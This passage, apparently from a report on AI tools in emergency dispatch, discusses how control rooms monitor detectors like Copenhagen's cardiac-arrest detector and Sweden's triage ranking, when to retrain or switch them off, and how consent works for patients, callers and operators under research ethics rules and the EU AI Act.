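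Counting alerts is quick and needs no outcome data. If a detector that normally raises 80 alerts a week suddenly raises 40, something has probably broken. But the count is a poor measure of missed patients, because most alerts are false. At Copenhagen's rates, a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% would cut the number of alerts by only about 2%.

A better way to check the software is to replay a fixed set of old recordings with known outcomes, which avoids waiting for new cardiac arrests. If the detector recognised 170 of 200 recorded cardiac arrests last month and recognises 150 of them now, the software has got worse. A small control room could borrow recordings from a larger one if the callers and scripts were similar and the law allowed it.

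Replaying old calls cannot show that callers have changed or that operators have started asking different questions. Copenhagen's detector used the operator's words as well as the caller's, so a new script could make it less accurate even if the software stayed the same. A control room should therefore review its detector whenever it changes its script or telephone system, rather than wait for statistics to show a problem.

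None of this tests the operators. To test them, a small control room would have to rely mainly on simulated calls that include some wrong AI outputs, and operators may be more careful in an exercise than at the end of a night shift.

### When to retrain the tool

The Swedish trial's monitoring committee watched for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. Drift can occur when dispatch staff start writing their notes differently or different patients start calling, because a model trained on old records then fits less well. The committee tracked how closely each patient's risk score matched the early-warning score the patient later had, regardless of whether dispatchers had seen the ranking.

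Early in the trial, the committee thought it saw signs that the model was declining, and the researchers retrained it on newer data in December 2021. They updated it again in June 2024, when the second region joined, and made no other changes to it. In their final analysis, they found no steady decline in the months after either update.

This is good practice, and few control rooms are likely to do as much. It also shows how hard it is to decide when to retrain a model. The early decline may have been chance, and the researchers could not find out once they had retrained the model. A control room should decide in advance how large a drop will trigger retraining, or its managers will be tempted to explain away bad months.

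The committee's method tested the model and not the dispatchers. Evidence that overrides made decisions worse did not appear until 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. If the committee had also compared overrides of right and wrong rankings during the trial, dispatchers might have learned much earlier that their overrides did more harm than good. The committee was also responsible for dealing with reported safety problems and identified none. This is mildly reassuring, but a dispatcher who sends the ambulance to the wrong one of two patients may never know there was a mistake to report.

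Operators and reviewers also have to start assessing the model again each time it is retrained. Operators who have learned when to distrust the old model may be wrong about the new one, and reviewers need new cases to judge it. The Swedish model had three versions in 46 months, and two of them were in use for ten months or less. Where it takes 16 months to detect a serious fall in sensitivity, a version used that briefly would be replaced before anyone could tell whether it worked.

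The table of overrides helps managers tell whether the tool has got worse or operators have stopped checking it. If the tool is right as often as before but operators now reject right and wrong outputs at the same rate, managers should look at workload, operator training and the design of the screen rather than retrain the tool.

### Switching off, and working without the tool

Some faults require switching the tool off immediately, including transcripts with invented sentences, outputs attached to the wrong call, and alerts that arrive too late to inform the operator's decision. The shift supervisor needs the authority to switch it off without first calling a manager.

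The fallback procedures that Lee and colleagues recommend depend on operators knowing when the software has been interrupted. Copenhagen's detector showed only positive predictions, so a blank screen could mean either that it had found no sign of a cardiac arrest or that it was not processing the call. A small light showing that the software is processing the call would solve much of the problem.

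During an outage, operators should go back to the ordinary script and set priorities themselves. If software normally orders the queue, somebody has to check the order it left, because patients may have got worse since the last update. Staff should record when the outage began and ended, so that reviewers do not mistake calls taken during the outage for ones the tool assessed.

Outages can also show whether operators have lost skill. If they recognise fewer cardiac arrests without the tool than they did before the control room introduced it, they have probably come to depend on it. But the comparison is fair only if outages happen at random. Overloaded servers probably fail most often when the room is busy, which is when operators would do worse anyway. Switching the tool off for a few planned shifts would give a fairer comparison, but operators might miss cardiac arrests that the tool would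 have detected.

### What reviewers found in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's detector has had more outside scrutiny than most control-room tools. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes an assessment of it that used Z-Inspection, a procedure in which experts from several fields discuss how people use a system and list the problems they see. Four groups worked separately, so that no single view would dominate, and then agreed on a common list. They sorted the problems under the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published in 2019.

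The assessment was only partly independent. The paper describes it as a self-assessment by outside experts together with the detector's owner, and two researchers from the emergency service co-wrote the paper. The team excluded the supplier to avoid a conflict of interest, so the team members never saw how the model worked. But they received anonymised data without audio and used them to reproduce the trial's results.

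The team's ten findings include basic questions that the service had not settled. It was unclear whether the detector was supposed to advise operators or direct them, whether they had to justify disregarding an alert, and how much improvement would make the tool worth using. The team found no justification for the chosen balance between missed arrests and false alerts. The detector was not certified as a medical device, although the team thought it very likely that it should count as one.

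Without answers to these questions, reviewers have no standard to measure against. If nobody has decided how many false alerts are acceptable, reviewers cannot tell whether a rise is too large. They also cannot say whether operators ignore alerts too often if operators have never learned how far they should follow them.

The team also heard that the detector missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke no Danish, had a heavy dialect, or were not beside the patient. The language problem arose because the software looked for Danish words in all speech, even English, whereas some dispatchers could switch languages. The team recommended training the model on a more representative set of calls, or warning operators when the model was likely to handle a call badly. A warning seems the better short-term remedy, because operators would then know not to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance.

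It also recommended explaining the predictions, involving patients and callers, studying how the operator's questions affect the model, and asking the authorities about certification. The team admitted that it could not make the service follow any of these recommendations.

*When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) supported this concern with an error analysis that linked missed arrests to language barriers. Lee and colleagues describe it as an evaluation after the tool's introduction, but it covers testing done during the randomised trial, so it provides little evidence about how the detector or the operators performed in routine use. It was also published more than three years after that testing ended. The analysis is useful for designing the next model, but it came far too late to protect callers from this one's errors.

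The service put the detector into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results were published. In *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), Region Hovedstaden's catalogue of AI projects, the service's director, Freddy Lippert, says the detector makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That is roughly the gap between the detector and the operators when each worked separately. The trial found no significant improvement when operators worked with the detector, which is the relevant result for a tool that only gives advice. An organisation cannot detect a failure of oversight by measuring the accuracy of its software.

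It is unclear how much changed after the assessment. The team promised a second paper that would verify its claims and give final recommendations. But later work on the detector by team members, including Amann and colleagues and Hildt, has mostly been about the missing explanations.

### Callers who cannot report a mistake

Corti, which built Copenhagen's detector with the emergency service, also supplies Seattle's fire department. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the department used Corti's AI to help dispatchers decide which callers did not need a rapid response. Live prompts to send callers to a nurse line began in December 2023, according to The Next Web.

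Diverted calls are particularly hard to monitor. If the nurse line handles a call and no ambulance goes, no crew is there to record that the patient was seriously ill. The control room has to follow these patients through hospital records or ring them back. Complaints might reveal some mistakes, but callers who did not know that AI was involved could hardly report that it had made one. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that someone wrongly diverted from 911 "has a right to know how it happened". Telling callers that AI was involved would also help the department, because they may be the first to discover a mistake.

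A newspaper investigation brought the case to public attention. New Orleans did better by auditing its tool's early calls, though its own staff reviewed them. Neither example shows whether a control room would notice if its operators gradually stopped checking.

### Testing the monitoring itself

A control room could check whether alerts still change what operators do by continuing to hide a small random share of them after a trial ends and comparing those calls with the rest. But hiding 5% of alerts in Copenhagen would affect only about 35 cardiac arrests a year, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. It would also withhold possible help from those patients.

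A safer test would use old logs. Researchers could copy a year of matched records from several control rooms and alter some of the copies. In one altered copy, operators' overrides might become random from a certain week. In another, the detector might start to miss more callers who speak the local language badly. The people who normally review the logs would then examine all the copies without knowing which had been altered.

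The researchers would count how many planted failures the reviewers found, how many more patients would have been missed before each was found, and how often the reviewers reported a failure in an unaltered copy of the log. No patient would be at risk, and small control rooms could take part on equal terms. The test would not cover failures that leave no trace in the log, but a control room could hardly rely on reviewers to notice those if they could not find the ones that do.

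## Consent of callers and patients when a tool is tested

Researchers can use old logs to test reviewers, but not to learn how operators will respond to a new alert. The tool must eventually be tried in real emergencies, where the people involved cannot properly consider an information sheet. A patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious, and the caller may be giving her chest compressions. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* cites evidence that the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. Taking even one minute to explain the study could easily do more harm than the tool would prevent.

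### What valid consent requires

Research ethics usually requires that a person be capable of deciding whether to take part, and that researchers tell her the study's purpose, its risks and what will happen to her data. She must understand this, choose freely and say yes, and she can change her mind later.

An emergency call leaves little room for informed consent. An unconscious patient cannot decide. Callers usually can, but they have no time to understand the study, and their choice would hardly be free because they may think that help depends on their answer.

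The caller and the patient also have different things to consent to. The caller can agree to software analysing her own voice, but she normally cannot consent for a neighbour because she is not the neighbour's legal representative. In many countries, even a spouse does not automatically have that role. Yet most of the risk falls on the patient, whose ambulance may arrive earlier or later because of the tool and whose medical details the caller discloses. The caller and the patient are always different people in a cardiac arrest, but someone with a sore hip may make the call themselves and could perhaps answer a short question about consent.

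Nor can anyone identify beforehand the patient whose ambulance a false alert will delay, so no consent procedure covers her.

### No test without prior consent

Some people think a tool should not be tested on live calls unless the patient has agreed first. They hold that researchers may not use a person without her consent to learn something that will mainly benefit others, and that an emergency makes her more vulnerable but does not weaken her right to refuse.

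The Copenhagen trial shows why this view should be taken seriously. In 32 of the cardiac arrests that operators missed, the software had generated an alert but did not show it. Nobody knew whether seeing the alert would have helped, but a widow could reasonably object that chance determined whether the operator saw a warning about her husband.

Supporters of prior consent can add that researchers sometimes call it impossible when it is only inconvenient. The patients in the Swedish ranking trial were all low priority, and half of them waited 45 minutes or more for an ambulance to set off. Spangler and colleagues counted 51,782 potentially eligible patients in 46 months, or about 37 a day. If nurses had spent a minute asking each of them for permission during the first call, it would have taken less than 40 minutes a day in total. A minute is too short to explain a trial properly to a 77-year-old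 in pain (the median age was 77), and it keeps the next caller waiting, but prior consent was not obviously impossible.

Patients cannot give consent during a cardiac arrest, so requiring prior consent would rule out live trials of detectors. Enrolling volunteers in advance would take too long. If 5% of Copenhagen's residents signed up, about 48 of the roughly 950 arrests the detector flags there each year would involve a volunteer. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for 712, so the trial would take 15 years. Defenders of prior consent can accept this and rely on simulations, but they must then accept that control rooms will either do without such tools or adopt them with no live trial.

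### A waiver with safeguards

A consent waiver is an ethics committee's permission to run a study without asking participants beforehand. Researchers often combine it with an opt-out, telling participants about the study afterwards and letting them withdraw their data. The best argument for waivers is that banning research without consent would leave emergency patients to be treated mostly with untested methods. Under a waiver, an independent committee judges the risks for patients who cannot do so themselves.

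The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. It allows research on people who cannot consent only if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary characteristic of the group under study. Researchers must ask a legally authorised representative for consent. If no representative is available and the research cannot wait, they may go ahead without consent, provided that the protocol gives the reasons for including people who cannot consent and an ethics committee has approved the study. They must then obtain consent from the patient or a representative as soon as possible for the patient to stay in the study.

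The declaration requires explicit consent, which is stricter than an opt-out, where silence counts as consent. A cardiac-arrest trial fits the condition about the group, since every patient in it is unconscious. The Swedish trial fits poorly, because many of its patients could have answered for themselves. However, the declaration is not law, and national committees interpret it with some freedom.

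Since 1996, a US Food and Drug Administration regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency research without consent. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The patient must be unable to consent, and researchers must need to act before they can reach a representative. They must also have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Taking part must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and the study must be impracticable if consent is required.

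The regulation also requires researchers, before the study begins, to consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and to publish its plans and risks. An independent committee must monitor the data, and the researchers must publish the results. They must tell the patient or a relative about the study as soon as feasible, and if the patient dies first, they must tell the family where feasible.

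A trial of a cardiac-arrest detector could probably meet these conditions, because Copenhagen's operators missed more than a fifth of arrests. A trial like Sweden's could not, because low-priority patients are seldom in immediate danger. It would need a different American waiver, for research that poses no more than minimal risk. A committee might doubt that sending the ambulance to somebody else meets that standard. The FDA's rule also applies only to research the agency regulates, which depends on whether the tool counts as a medical device.

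Community consultation does not give residents a vote on the study, and those who attend a public meeting may not resemble the people who collapse at home. But it suits control rooms better than it suits most hospitals, because a control room serves a fixed area and usually answers to a public body. Residents could even be allowed to exclude their telephone numbers from the study, though a number identifies the caller rather than the patient. Seattle's residents would at least have learned from consultation that software was analysing their calls.

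### Treating the test as ordinary service improvement

Others think that a control room needs no research consent to test a tool. Control rooms already change their scripts, rotas and telephone systems without asking callers, even though a badly worded script can delay an ambulance as much as a bad alert. If a control room may give a new tool to every operator, it seems odd to require permission to give it to half of them and count the results. A consent rule that applies only to careful tests encourages control rooms to introduce tools without testing them. The British paediatrician Richard Smithells made a similar complaint in 1975, when he said that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients but not to give it to them all.

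This is a strong argument against making trials harder than routine use, but it could equally support stricter rules for routine use. It also leaves out a difference between the two. A control room that introduces a tool for everyone believes it will help each caller, whereas one that randomises withholds the tool from some callers in order to learn. Somebody outside the project should check that this is fair, because an organisation that can label its own trial "service improvement" is judging its own conduct.

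A study that falls outside health research law can still keep safeguards for patients. A Norwegian ethics committee decided that *Can video streaming improve first aid for injured patients?*, a study that used emergency-call recordings, fell outside the country's Health Research Act. Sikt, a national research-services agency, then waived the requirement for prior consent because patients might be unconscious or in a hurry to reach hospital. Ambulance crews still gave patients written information about the study and how to withdraw. A leaflet from the crew reaches a patient sooner than a letter, though an unconscious patient will need it again later.

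*Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a 2026 review, describes a possible compromise by Rose and Shapiro. They would require full consent for some AI tools and only notification for others, depending on five factors: how autonomously the system acts, how far it departs from standard practice, how much it interacts with patients, the clinical risk, and the administrative burden. Tools that advise a clinician would generally need only notification, so a control room could test alerts like Copenhagen's after telling the public. Software that sent ambulances by itself would need full consent. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot give that, so the framework needs a waiver for such cases.

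People who favour the service-improvement view also rely on data-protection law, which allows health data to be used without consent on several grounds. The vital-interests ground suits software that is helping the current patient, but not research that will help future patients. For researchers in public bodies, a better fit is their public task, together with the GDPR's provision for scientific research. That provision requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

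A lawful ground for analysing a recording does not by itself allow researchers to change the response to the call. *Recital 141*, on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online guide to the Act, similarly distinguishes consent to take part in a test from consent to the use of personal data.

### What the AI Act requires of a live test

The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on sale or into service. But according to the text in the ETO AGORA database, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 regulate such tests for high-risk systems, and in 2026 the European Union extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. Like Articles 72 and 73, Articles 60 and 61 have formally applied since August 2026 but may not bind anyone until the high-risk classification applies.

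A provider must send a testing plan to the national authority. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law requires an express decision. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. The Copenhagen trial took 16 months and the Swedish one 46, so both would have exceeded the 12-month maximum.

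Article 61 requires informed consent before anyone takes part, which is impossible to obtain during a cardiac arrest. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61* lists what people must be told, including the aims of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, how long they will take part, and their right to refuse or withdraw without giving reasons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a further requirement to date and document the consent and give a copy to the person or their legal representative.

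The amended AI Act's only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, where asking for consent would prevent the test. A police control room might therefore be able to test a tool without consent when an ambulance control room could not, although ambulance patients are much less able to answer a request for consent. Article 68 of the EU Medical Device Regulation allows researchers to include a patient first and seek consent afterwards if, among other conditions, the emergency is sudden, the patient may benefit directly and the added risk is minimal. The AI Act leaves other laws on testing in place but does not include this emergency exception, so a test of a detector that counts as a medical device could comply with the Medical Device Regulation and still break the AI Act.

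Articles 60 and 61 cover tests before a system goes on sale or into service. A provider could therefore avoid the problem by completing the required checks, selling the detector, and leaving the control room to run a randomised trial afterwards under national research law. This may well be how such trials happen in Europe. Under the Act, patients would then have a right to refuse a tool before its approval but not once it was on sale, even if nobody had yet tested it with operators on live calls.

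### Can anyone reverse a dispatch?

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Tools that give advice easily meet this requirement, because an operator can ignore an alert or a ranking. Software that runs without showing operators anything also meets it easily.

Automatic dispatch is a more difficult case. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but if the crew has driven three minutes in the wrong direction, the next patient may wait six minutes longer, and the recall can't undo that delay. A recall is enough if the reversibility condition covers only the decision, but no test of automatic dispatch could meet the condition if it covers every consequence.

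The word "effectively" suggests a reading between these two, in which a person must be able to reverse the decision soon enough to prevent most of the harm. A control room could meet that standard by testing automatic dispatch only while several crews were free, or by starting with volunteers, as suggested earlier, but not by letting software send the last ambulance. A voice agent that tells callers they may hang up would probably not meet it either, unless an operator checked the call at once and rang back.

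### What researchers did in Copenhagen, Sweden and Norway

Three research teams working with emergency calls handled consent quite differently.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Live | Live | Recorded |
| Could the tool affect the response? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ethics committee | Waived the need for approval | Approved the trial and waived prior consent | Approved the study and waived confidentiality |
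| What patients were offered | No consent procedure | A letter and a chance to withdraw | A letter and a right to withdraw at any time |

In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues treated the dispatchers as the study's participants and obtained consent only from them. The Danish Patient Safety Authority approved the trial, and the team registered it with the data-protection agency. But the team did not enter it in the public trials register until August 2019, almost a year after it began.

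According to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, the researchers told the assessors that patients were not participants, explaining that a study of patients' outcomes would have required several centres or about eight years. That is a good reason not to measure survival, but it does not justify treating patients as non-participants, because whether someone is in a trial depends on what the trial may do to her, not on what the researchers measure. In their own results, Blomberg and colleagues describe 654 patients as "enrolled" and randomly assigned to a group. The assessors asked whether there should have been a formal ethical review, a community consultation, or consent from a relative or after the event. At the least, it would have been easy to give some form of public notice.

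The Swedish team did more. The national ethics authority reviewed the trial, and patients received the consent materials by post afterwards. Because the letter came after the decision about whose ambulance went first, it gave patients control over their data but not over the risk. The team also reports that patients and the public were not formally involved in the study, so nobody outside the profession helped decide whether the letter was a fair substitute for asking beforehand.

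*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model on recorded calls from Bergen, Norway, so the study could not delay anyone's ambulance. It intruded more on privacy than the Copenhagen study, though, because the team linked the calls to hospital records and prescriptions. A waiver of confidentiality, with a letter and a right to withdraw, seems proportionate for such a study.

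The Norwegian safeguards still had drawbacks. The team studied the path of 1,164 stroke patients through the service, and 33% of them had aphasia, a loss of language that can make a letter hard to read. On the committee's advice, the team excluded calls about psychiatry, pregnancy, childbirth and gynaecology, and all patients under 18, from the data for the model. This protected these groups from the research, but the team did not test the model on their calls, which a control room using it would still receive. Because the committee limited access to the data, one researcher had to identify the operators' errors with no colleague to check the classification.

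### What the Swedish opt-out cost

After removing repeated attempts, Spangler and colleagues had 1,495 comparisons between waiting patients. They lost 250 of these, or 17%, because a patient declined to take part. (Elsewhere they give the number as 306, perhaps because they counted before removing the repeated attempts.) A comparison needs all its patients, so one refusal also removes the others. With about 2.2 patients in each comparison, and assuming that they chose independently, the refusal rate per patient was

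1 − (1,245/1,495)^(1/2.2) ≈ 8%.

The true rate may be lower, because a patient who waited a long time could appear in several comparisons and remove all of them with one refusal. On the simple assumption, about 260 refusals also excluded about 300 people who had not objected.

Without the loss, the trial would have had almost exactly the 1,500 comparisons it had planned. If the effect had been the same, the confidence interval for the odds ratio would have run from about 1.02 to 1.60 instead of 1.00 to 1.63. This gain in precision is modest, but the result would no longer have been borderline.

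Opt-outs remove much more data from a trial when the tool ranks many patients at once. If 8% of patients refused, a trial of a detector that assesses one patient at a time would lose 8% of its cases, while a trial that compared whole queues of ten patients would lose 57% of its queues, because only 43% (0.92¹⁰) would have no refusals.

Bias is a greater worry than size. Spangler and colleagues report that the excluded patients had similar characteristics to those who stayed, but the published totals imply that refusals were not evenly spread between the two groups.

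| | Dispatcher saw the ranking | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons after removing repeated attempts | 819 | 676 |
| Lost because a patient declined | 159 (19%) | 91 (13%) |
| Analysed | 660 | 585 |

If every comparison were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 500 trials. Some patients appeared in several comparisons, so the actual probability is higher. The cause of the gap is hard to guess because patients did not know which group they had been in.

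The gap probably does not explain the whole benefit of the ranking. Assuming the control group did as well in the lost comparisons as in the others, the benefit would disappear only if dispatchers with the ranking had chosen correctly in about 38% of their lost comparisons, much worse than chance. But a far smaller difference could change whether such a borderline result was statistically significant.

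The refusal rate in Norway may have been similar. Iversen and colleagues started with 1,303 stroke patients and excluded 139 (11%) because consent or dispatch records were missing. They do not report the two reasons separately, so the refusal rate was below 11%, but the exact figure is unknown.

### Patients who died

Patients can opt out afterwards only if they survive. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* reports that generally fewer than 10% of people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. At that rate, at most 65 of Copenhagen's 654 patients could have replied to a letter, and some of them would have had brain damage.

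Letting survivors withdraw their data can distort a trial's results as well as raise ethical problems. Suppose 14% of patients survive and 8% of the survivors withdraw, while nobody withdraws on behalf of the dead. Measured survival then falls to 13%. If survivors withdraw at the same rate in both groups, the comparison between the groups changes little. But if 4% of survivors withdraw from one group and 12% from the other, the measured rates become 13.5% and 12.5%. That false difference is half the two-point improvement that a trial of approval would be designed to detect.

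Researchers could largely avoid the problem by asking the ethics committee for permission to keep a record, without names, of whether each patient was alive after 30 days. They could still delete the recording and medical details of a patient who withdrew. The letter would have to say plainly that the survival record would be kept, because somebody who reads "withdraw" will probably expect everything to be deleted.

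Deciding whether to write to bereaved families is harder. A letter might tell a man that the software had flagged his wife's possible cardiac arrest but the alert was hidden for the trial. He might blame himself, the operator or the researchers for a death that no alert would have prevented. Yet if nobody writes, the families with most reason to object are the least likely to find out. The American rule favours telling them. The GDPR gives researchers less guidance because it does not cover the dead. Countries can extend protection to them, and Denmark does so for ten years after death. Researchers could reasonably publish a notice for everyone and, after a few months, send bereaved families a short letter offering details to those who want them.

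### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly factual, because people who favour waivers assume that most patients and families would accept one, and people who insist on prior consent doubt it. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies had asked people about their concerns, so expert opinion dominates the field. The Swedish letters are weak evidence of acceptance, because some of the about 92% of patients who did not refuse may never have opened the envelope.

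Research on other emergency trials is more encouraging. Neal Dickert and colleagues interviewed patients and relatives from an American trial of seizure drugs that had used the FDA's exception from informed consent, and reported in 2013 that most were glad to have been included. But every patient in that trial received one of two established drugs. People might feel differently about a trial in which software hid a warning.

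A better study would interview people who had been in a trial of a control-room tool, including families of patients who died. It would ask separately about analysing a recording, showing an operator an alert, withholding an alert, and sending an ambulance automatically. If nearly everyone accepted the first two and many objected to the last two, ethics committees could reserve the strictest safeguards for the last two. The researchers would need to interview some people before telling them the trial's results, since a family may accept a waiver of consent more readily after learning that the tool made no difference.

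A control room could also test whether asking callers for consent is impracticable. For a month, nurses could ask low-priority callers one short consent question, and researchers could record how long it took, how many people refused, and how many could explain a day later what they had agreed to. If it took 20 seconds and most people understood, a waiver of consent for trials like Sweden's would be hard to defend. If few understood, prior consent would be little more than a formality, and a public notice with an opt-out would probably serve patients better.

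Surveys cannot show whether a majority's approval justifies including someone who would have refused. An advance opt-out would help the few people who know about the trial and feel strongly about taking part. For everyone else, a committee has to choose between the risk of including patients against their wishes and the risk of leaving all patients with tools that nobody has properly tested.

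## Consent and protection of operators and exercise volunteers

Operators may not feel free to refuse a trial, because they depend on the organisation that wants it. Unlike a patient in cardiac arrest, an operator can read an information sheet and decide whether to sign a consent form. But she may give the answer she thinks her manager wants, because the same manager approves her leave and writes her appraisal.

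Operators are research participants because a trial of a control-room tool is largely a study of what they do with it. In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues measured how often and how quickly operators recognised a cardiac arrest. The software stored the exact time of every alert, including the ones operators ignored. Researchers need this record, but a manager could read it as a list of employees' mistakes.

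In the Copenhagen randomised trial, all the dispatchers took part and gave written consent. For the Swedish one, Spangler and colleagues describe the letters to patients but no consent from dispatchers, and the trial's registration, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, lists only patients as participants. The team may have asked dispatchers informally. It had good reason to, because it planned from the start to measure how often they followed the ranking. The log also recorded what looked like repeated attempts by some dispatchers to get the ranking. Each Swedish control room has one ambulance dispatcher on duty at a time, so a manager with the log and the rota could have worked out which dispatchers these were.

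### What free consent needs at work

The invitation to take part should come from somebody with no power over the operator's job. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo, recruited at an annual training course and through a post on the control room's internal website. The interviewer had no personal or clinical relationship with any of them. *Protocol*, the plan for a trial of simulation training at 911 centers in the western United States, describes repeated calls for volunteers by flyer, email and word of mouth. Dispatchers signed a consent form before the researchers assigned them to a group. By contrast, *The SEE-IT Trial*, a British study of live video from callers' phones, invited staff to its survey through their managers. This does little harm if the manager forwards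 a link to everyone and never learns who replied, but it would be a poor way to recruit for a trial that records mistakes.

Volunteers recruited by open invitation may not resemble their colleagues. In Oslo, 13 of the 15 volunteers were women, compared with 70% of all dispatchers there. This matters little in interviews meant to collect a range of views. It would matter more in a trial of alerts, because dispatchers who distrust the software might not volunteer, and researchers most need to see how those dispatchers react.

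Researchers therefore have a reason to want every dispatcher to consent, as all of the roughly 65 in Copenhagen did. That unanimity is a little surprising. If each dispatcher had independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, all of them would have agreed only about one time in 28 (0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 0.036). Colleagues influence one another, so the real odds were better. Either nearly everyone was keen or some people found it hard to say no, and researchers can't tell which from the signed consent forms.

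An operator can refuse to take part without penalty only if her manager doesn't find out or can't act on the refusal. Researchers can keep the list of names themselves so that managers don't see it. They also need to make sure operators have time to take part. Jamtli and colleagues arranged for interviews to count as working hours, which dispatchers could take back as time off. Without this arrangement, dispatchers with children or second jobs would have had less choice about taking part.

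An operator cannot always withdraw fully from a study. *Informed consent form*, from a trial of simulation training in CPR instructions, states that participants can withdraw at any point. An operator can stop attending the sessions, but she cannot stop taking real cardiac-arrest calls, which the trial also studies. The form should therefore state what happens to the records of her calls if she withdraws. Researchers rarely need to know who she is, so they could keep the records under a code and destroy the link to her name. This would not have protected the Swedish dispatchers, because the time of a decision was enough to identify them.

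Where anonymity is that weak, participants need a rule about how the employer may use the data. Jamtli and colleagues told dispatchers that they would not discuss anyone's answers or performance with management. In the interviews, some dispatchers admitted sending ambulances because patients met a criterion in the protocol, even though they did not think the patients needed them. Few people would volunteer that to the person who appraises them, so the assurance probably mattered.

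Researchers should not promise complete secrecy. Someone reviewing recordings might hear an operator deliberately leave a caller without help, and a court might demand the recordings after a death. It is fairer to tell participants beforehand which kinds of conduct the researchers would report, and to whom. The list should be short and should exclude honest mistakes, because the trial is meant to study them.

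### Refusing a tool that is on every desk

Software can usually hide a tool from one operator. Copenhagen's system already hid half of the alerts, so it could have hidden all of them from an operator who refused. Her callers would then have received the same service as before the trial. In Sweden, a dispatcher could avoid the ranking by not pressing the button.

Individual refusal is much less practical when researchers randomise whole shifts, as they probably should in a trial of approval. If 10% of operators refuse and four work on each shift, about a third of shifts (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%) will include somebody who refused. The control room could put these operators on shifts outside the trial, but moving someone from days to nights because she refused would penalise her. If the software sends ambulances by itself, an operator who refused cannot avoid it on any shift in the trial.

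In that situation, an operator can refuse to let researchers analyse her decisions, but she cannot refuse to work with the tool. The consent form should state this plainly. Asking her to "agree to take part" in something that will happen anyway makes the trial look voluntary when it isn't.

For four months in 2023, researchers in the Central Denmark Region compared emergency calls that used live video with calls by telephone only. According to the study's registry entry on trials.co, the ambulance service's management board had already decided to introduce video, and staged the rollout so that the trial could take place. *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls* reports that the ethics committee waived informed consent, partly because video was by then a standard procedure that management had approved. A staged rollout is much better than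 an unstudied one, but an employer could avoid asking anyone for consent by approving a tool first and then calling the trial part of normal work.

### Exercises and the people who play victims

Control rooms and rescue services also test technology in exercises, with volunteers who play callers or casualties. Search and Rescue, an EU-funded project that began in 2020, planned seven field pilots of equipment including drones, sensors and rescue robots, and of a shared data platform for commanders. Its documents show in detail how such projects handle consent, although it was not a trial of control-room AI.

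Search and Rescue's *Ethical Protocol* (2020) required each partner to obtain an ethics opinion before any research involving people. A partner without an ethics committee could use another body's, such as a university's, or turn to the project's own Ethical Board. The Board was to have four members from partner organisations, none of them employed on the project, and two unpaid outsiders. The protocol explains that a board is needed because everyone in a project wants it to succeed, deadlines are tight, and ethical problems may never come up for discussion. The Board was to hold at least two main meetings remotely, which seems few for seven pilots.

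The Austrian pilot was a one-day exercise led by the research arm of Johanniter, an ambulance and relief organisation. Rescuers would respond to imaginary storm damage at a railway station, where volunteers hid as victims. Johanniter recruited these volunteers from its own staff, including its research department and patient-transport service. Its internal ethics committee approved the exercise in March 2021. Most of the committee's members were the organisation's own, but one was a specialist in employment law. Control rooms would benefit from including such a specialist in their own ethics reviews.

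Search and Rescue's *S&R Use Case 3* contains the information sheet and consent form. Only adults could take part, and they could stop at any time. The data might include their location, heart rate and blood pressure, and the project would keep it for up to six months after the project ended. The legal basis was consent, which is awkward because the project's own protocol lists employees among the people who may be unable to refuse easily, and European data-protection authorities doubt that employees' consent to their employer is usually free. The form also combined agreement to join the exercise with agreement to the use of personal data. Two separate questions would be better, since someone may be willing to join the exercise but not want her employer's research arm to have her blood pressure readings.

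Medical sensors can also reveal an illness that the volunteer did not know about. The form let people choose whether to be told of such a finding. Even when a volunteer had chosen to be told, the researcher had to report the finding within three days to the project's coordinator, the Ethical Board and the European Commission, and the coordinator then discussed with a Commission official whether to tell the volunteer. In an emergency, the coordinator and the official could decide without the board's advice. A volunteer with a dangerous heart rhythm should hear about it from a medic on site within minutes.

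The rules for employees were better. Staff needed a certain number of training hours to stay operational, but could choose other training instead. The plan suggested using notices and sign-up sheets so that interested people would make the first approach. Choosing whether to take part could not affect anyone's appraisal or promotion, but this rule did not cover how people performed. A paramedic who sorted casualties badly in front of colleagues and cameras would need a second rule to stop her supervisor from using the recordings against her.

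The plan warned participants that they would work under time pressure, that organisers might surprise them, and that some risk of physical or mental harm would remain. First-aiders would be on site, and Johanniter offered a debriefing with trained peers and further psychological help on request. Volunteers playing victims would have their own briefing, and organisers would collect them from their hiding places if the weather turned bad.

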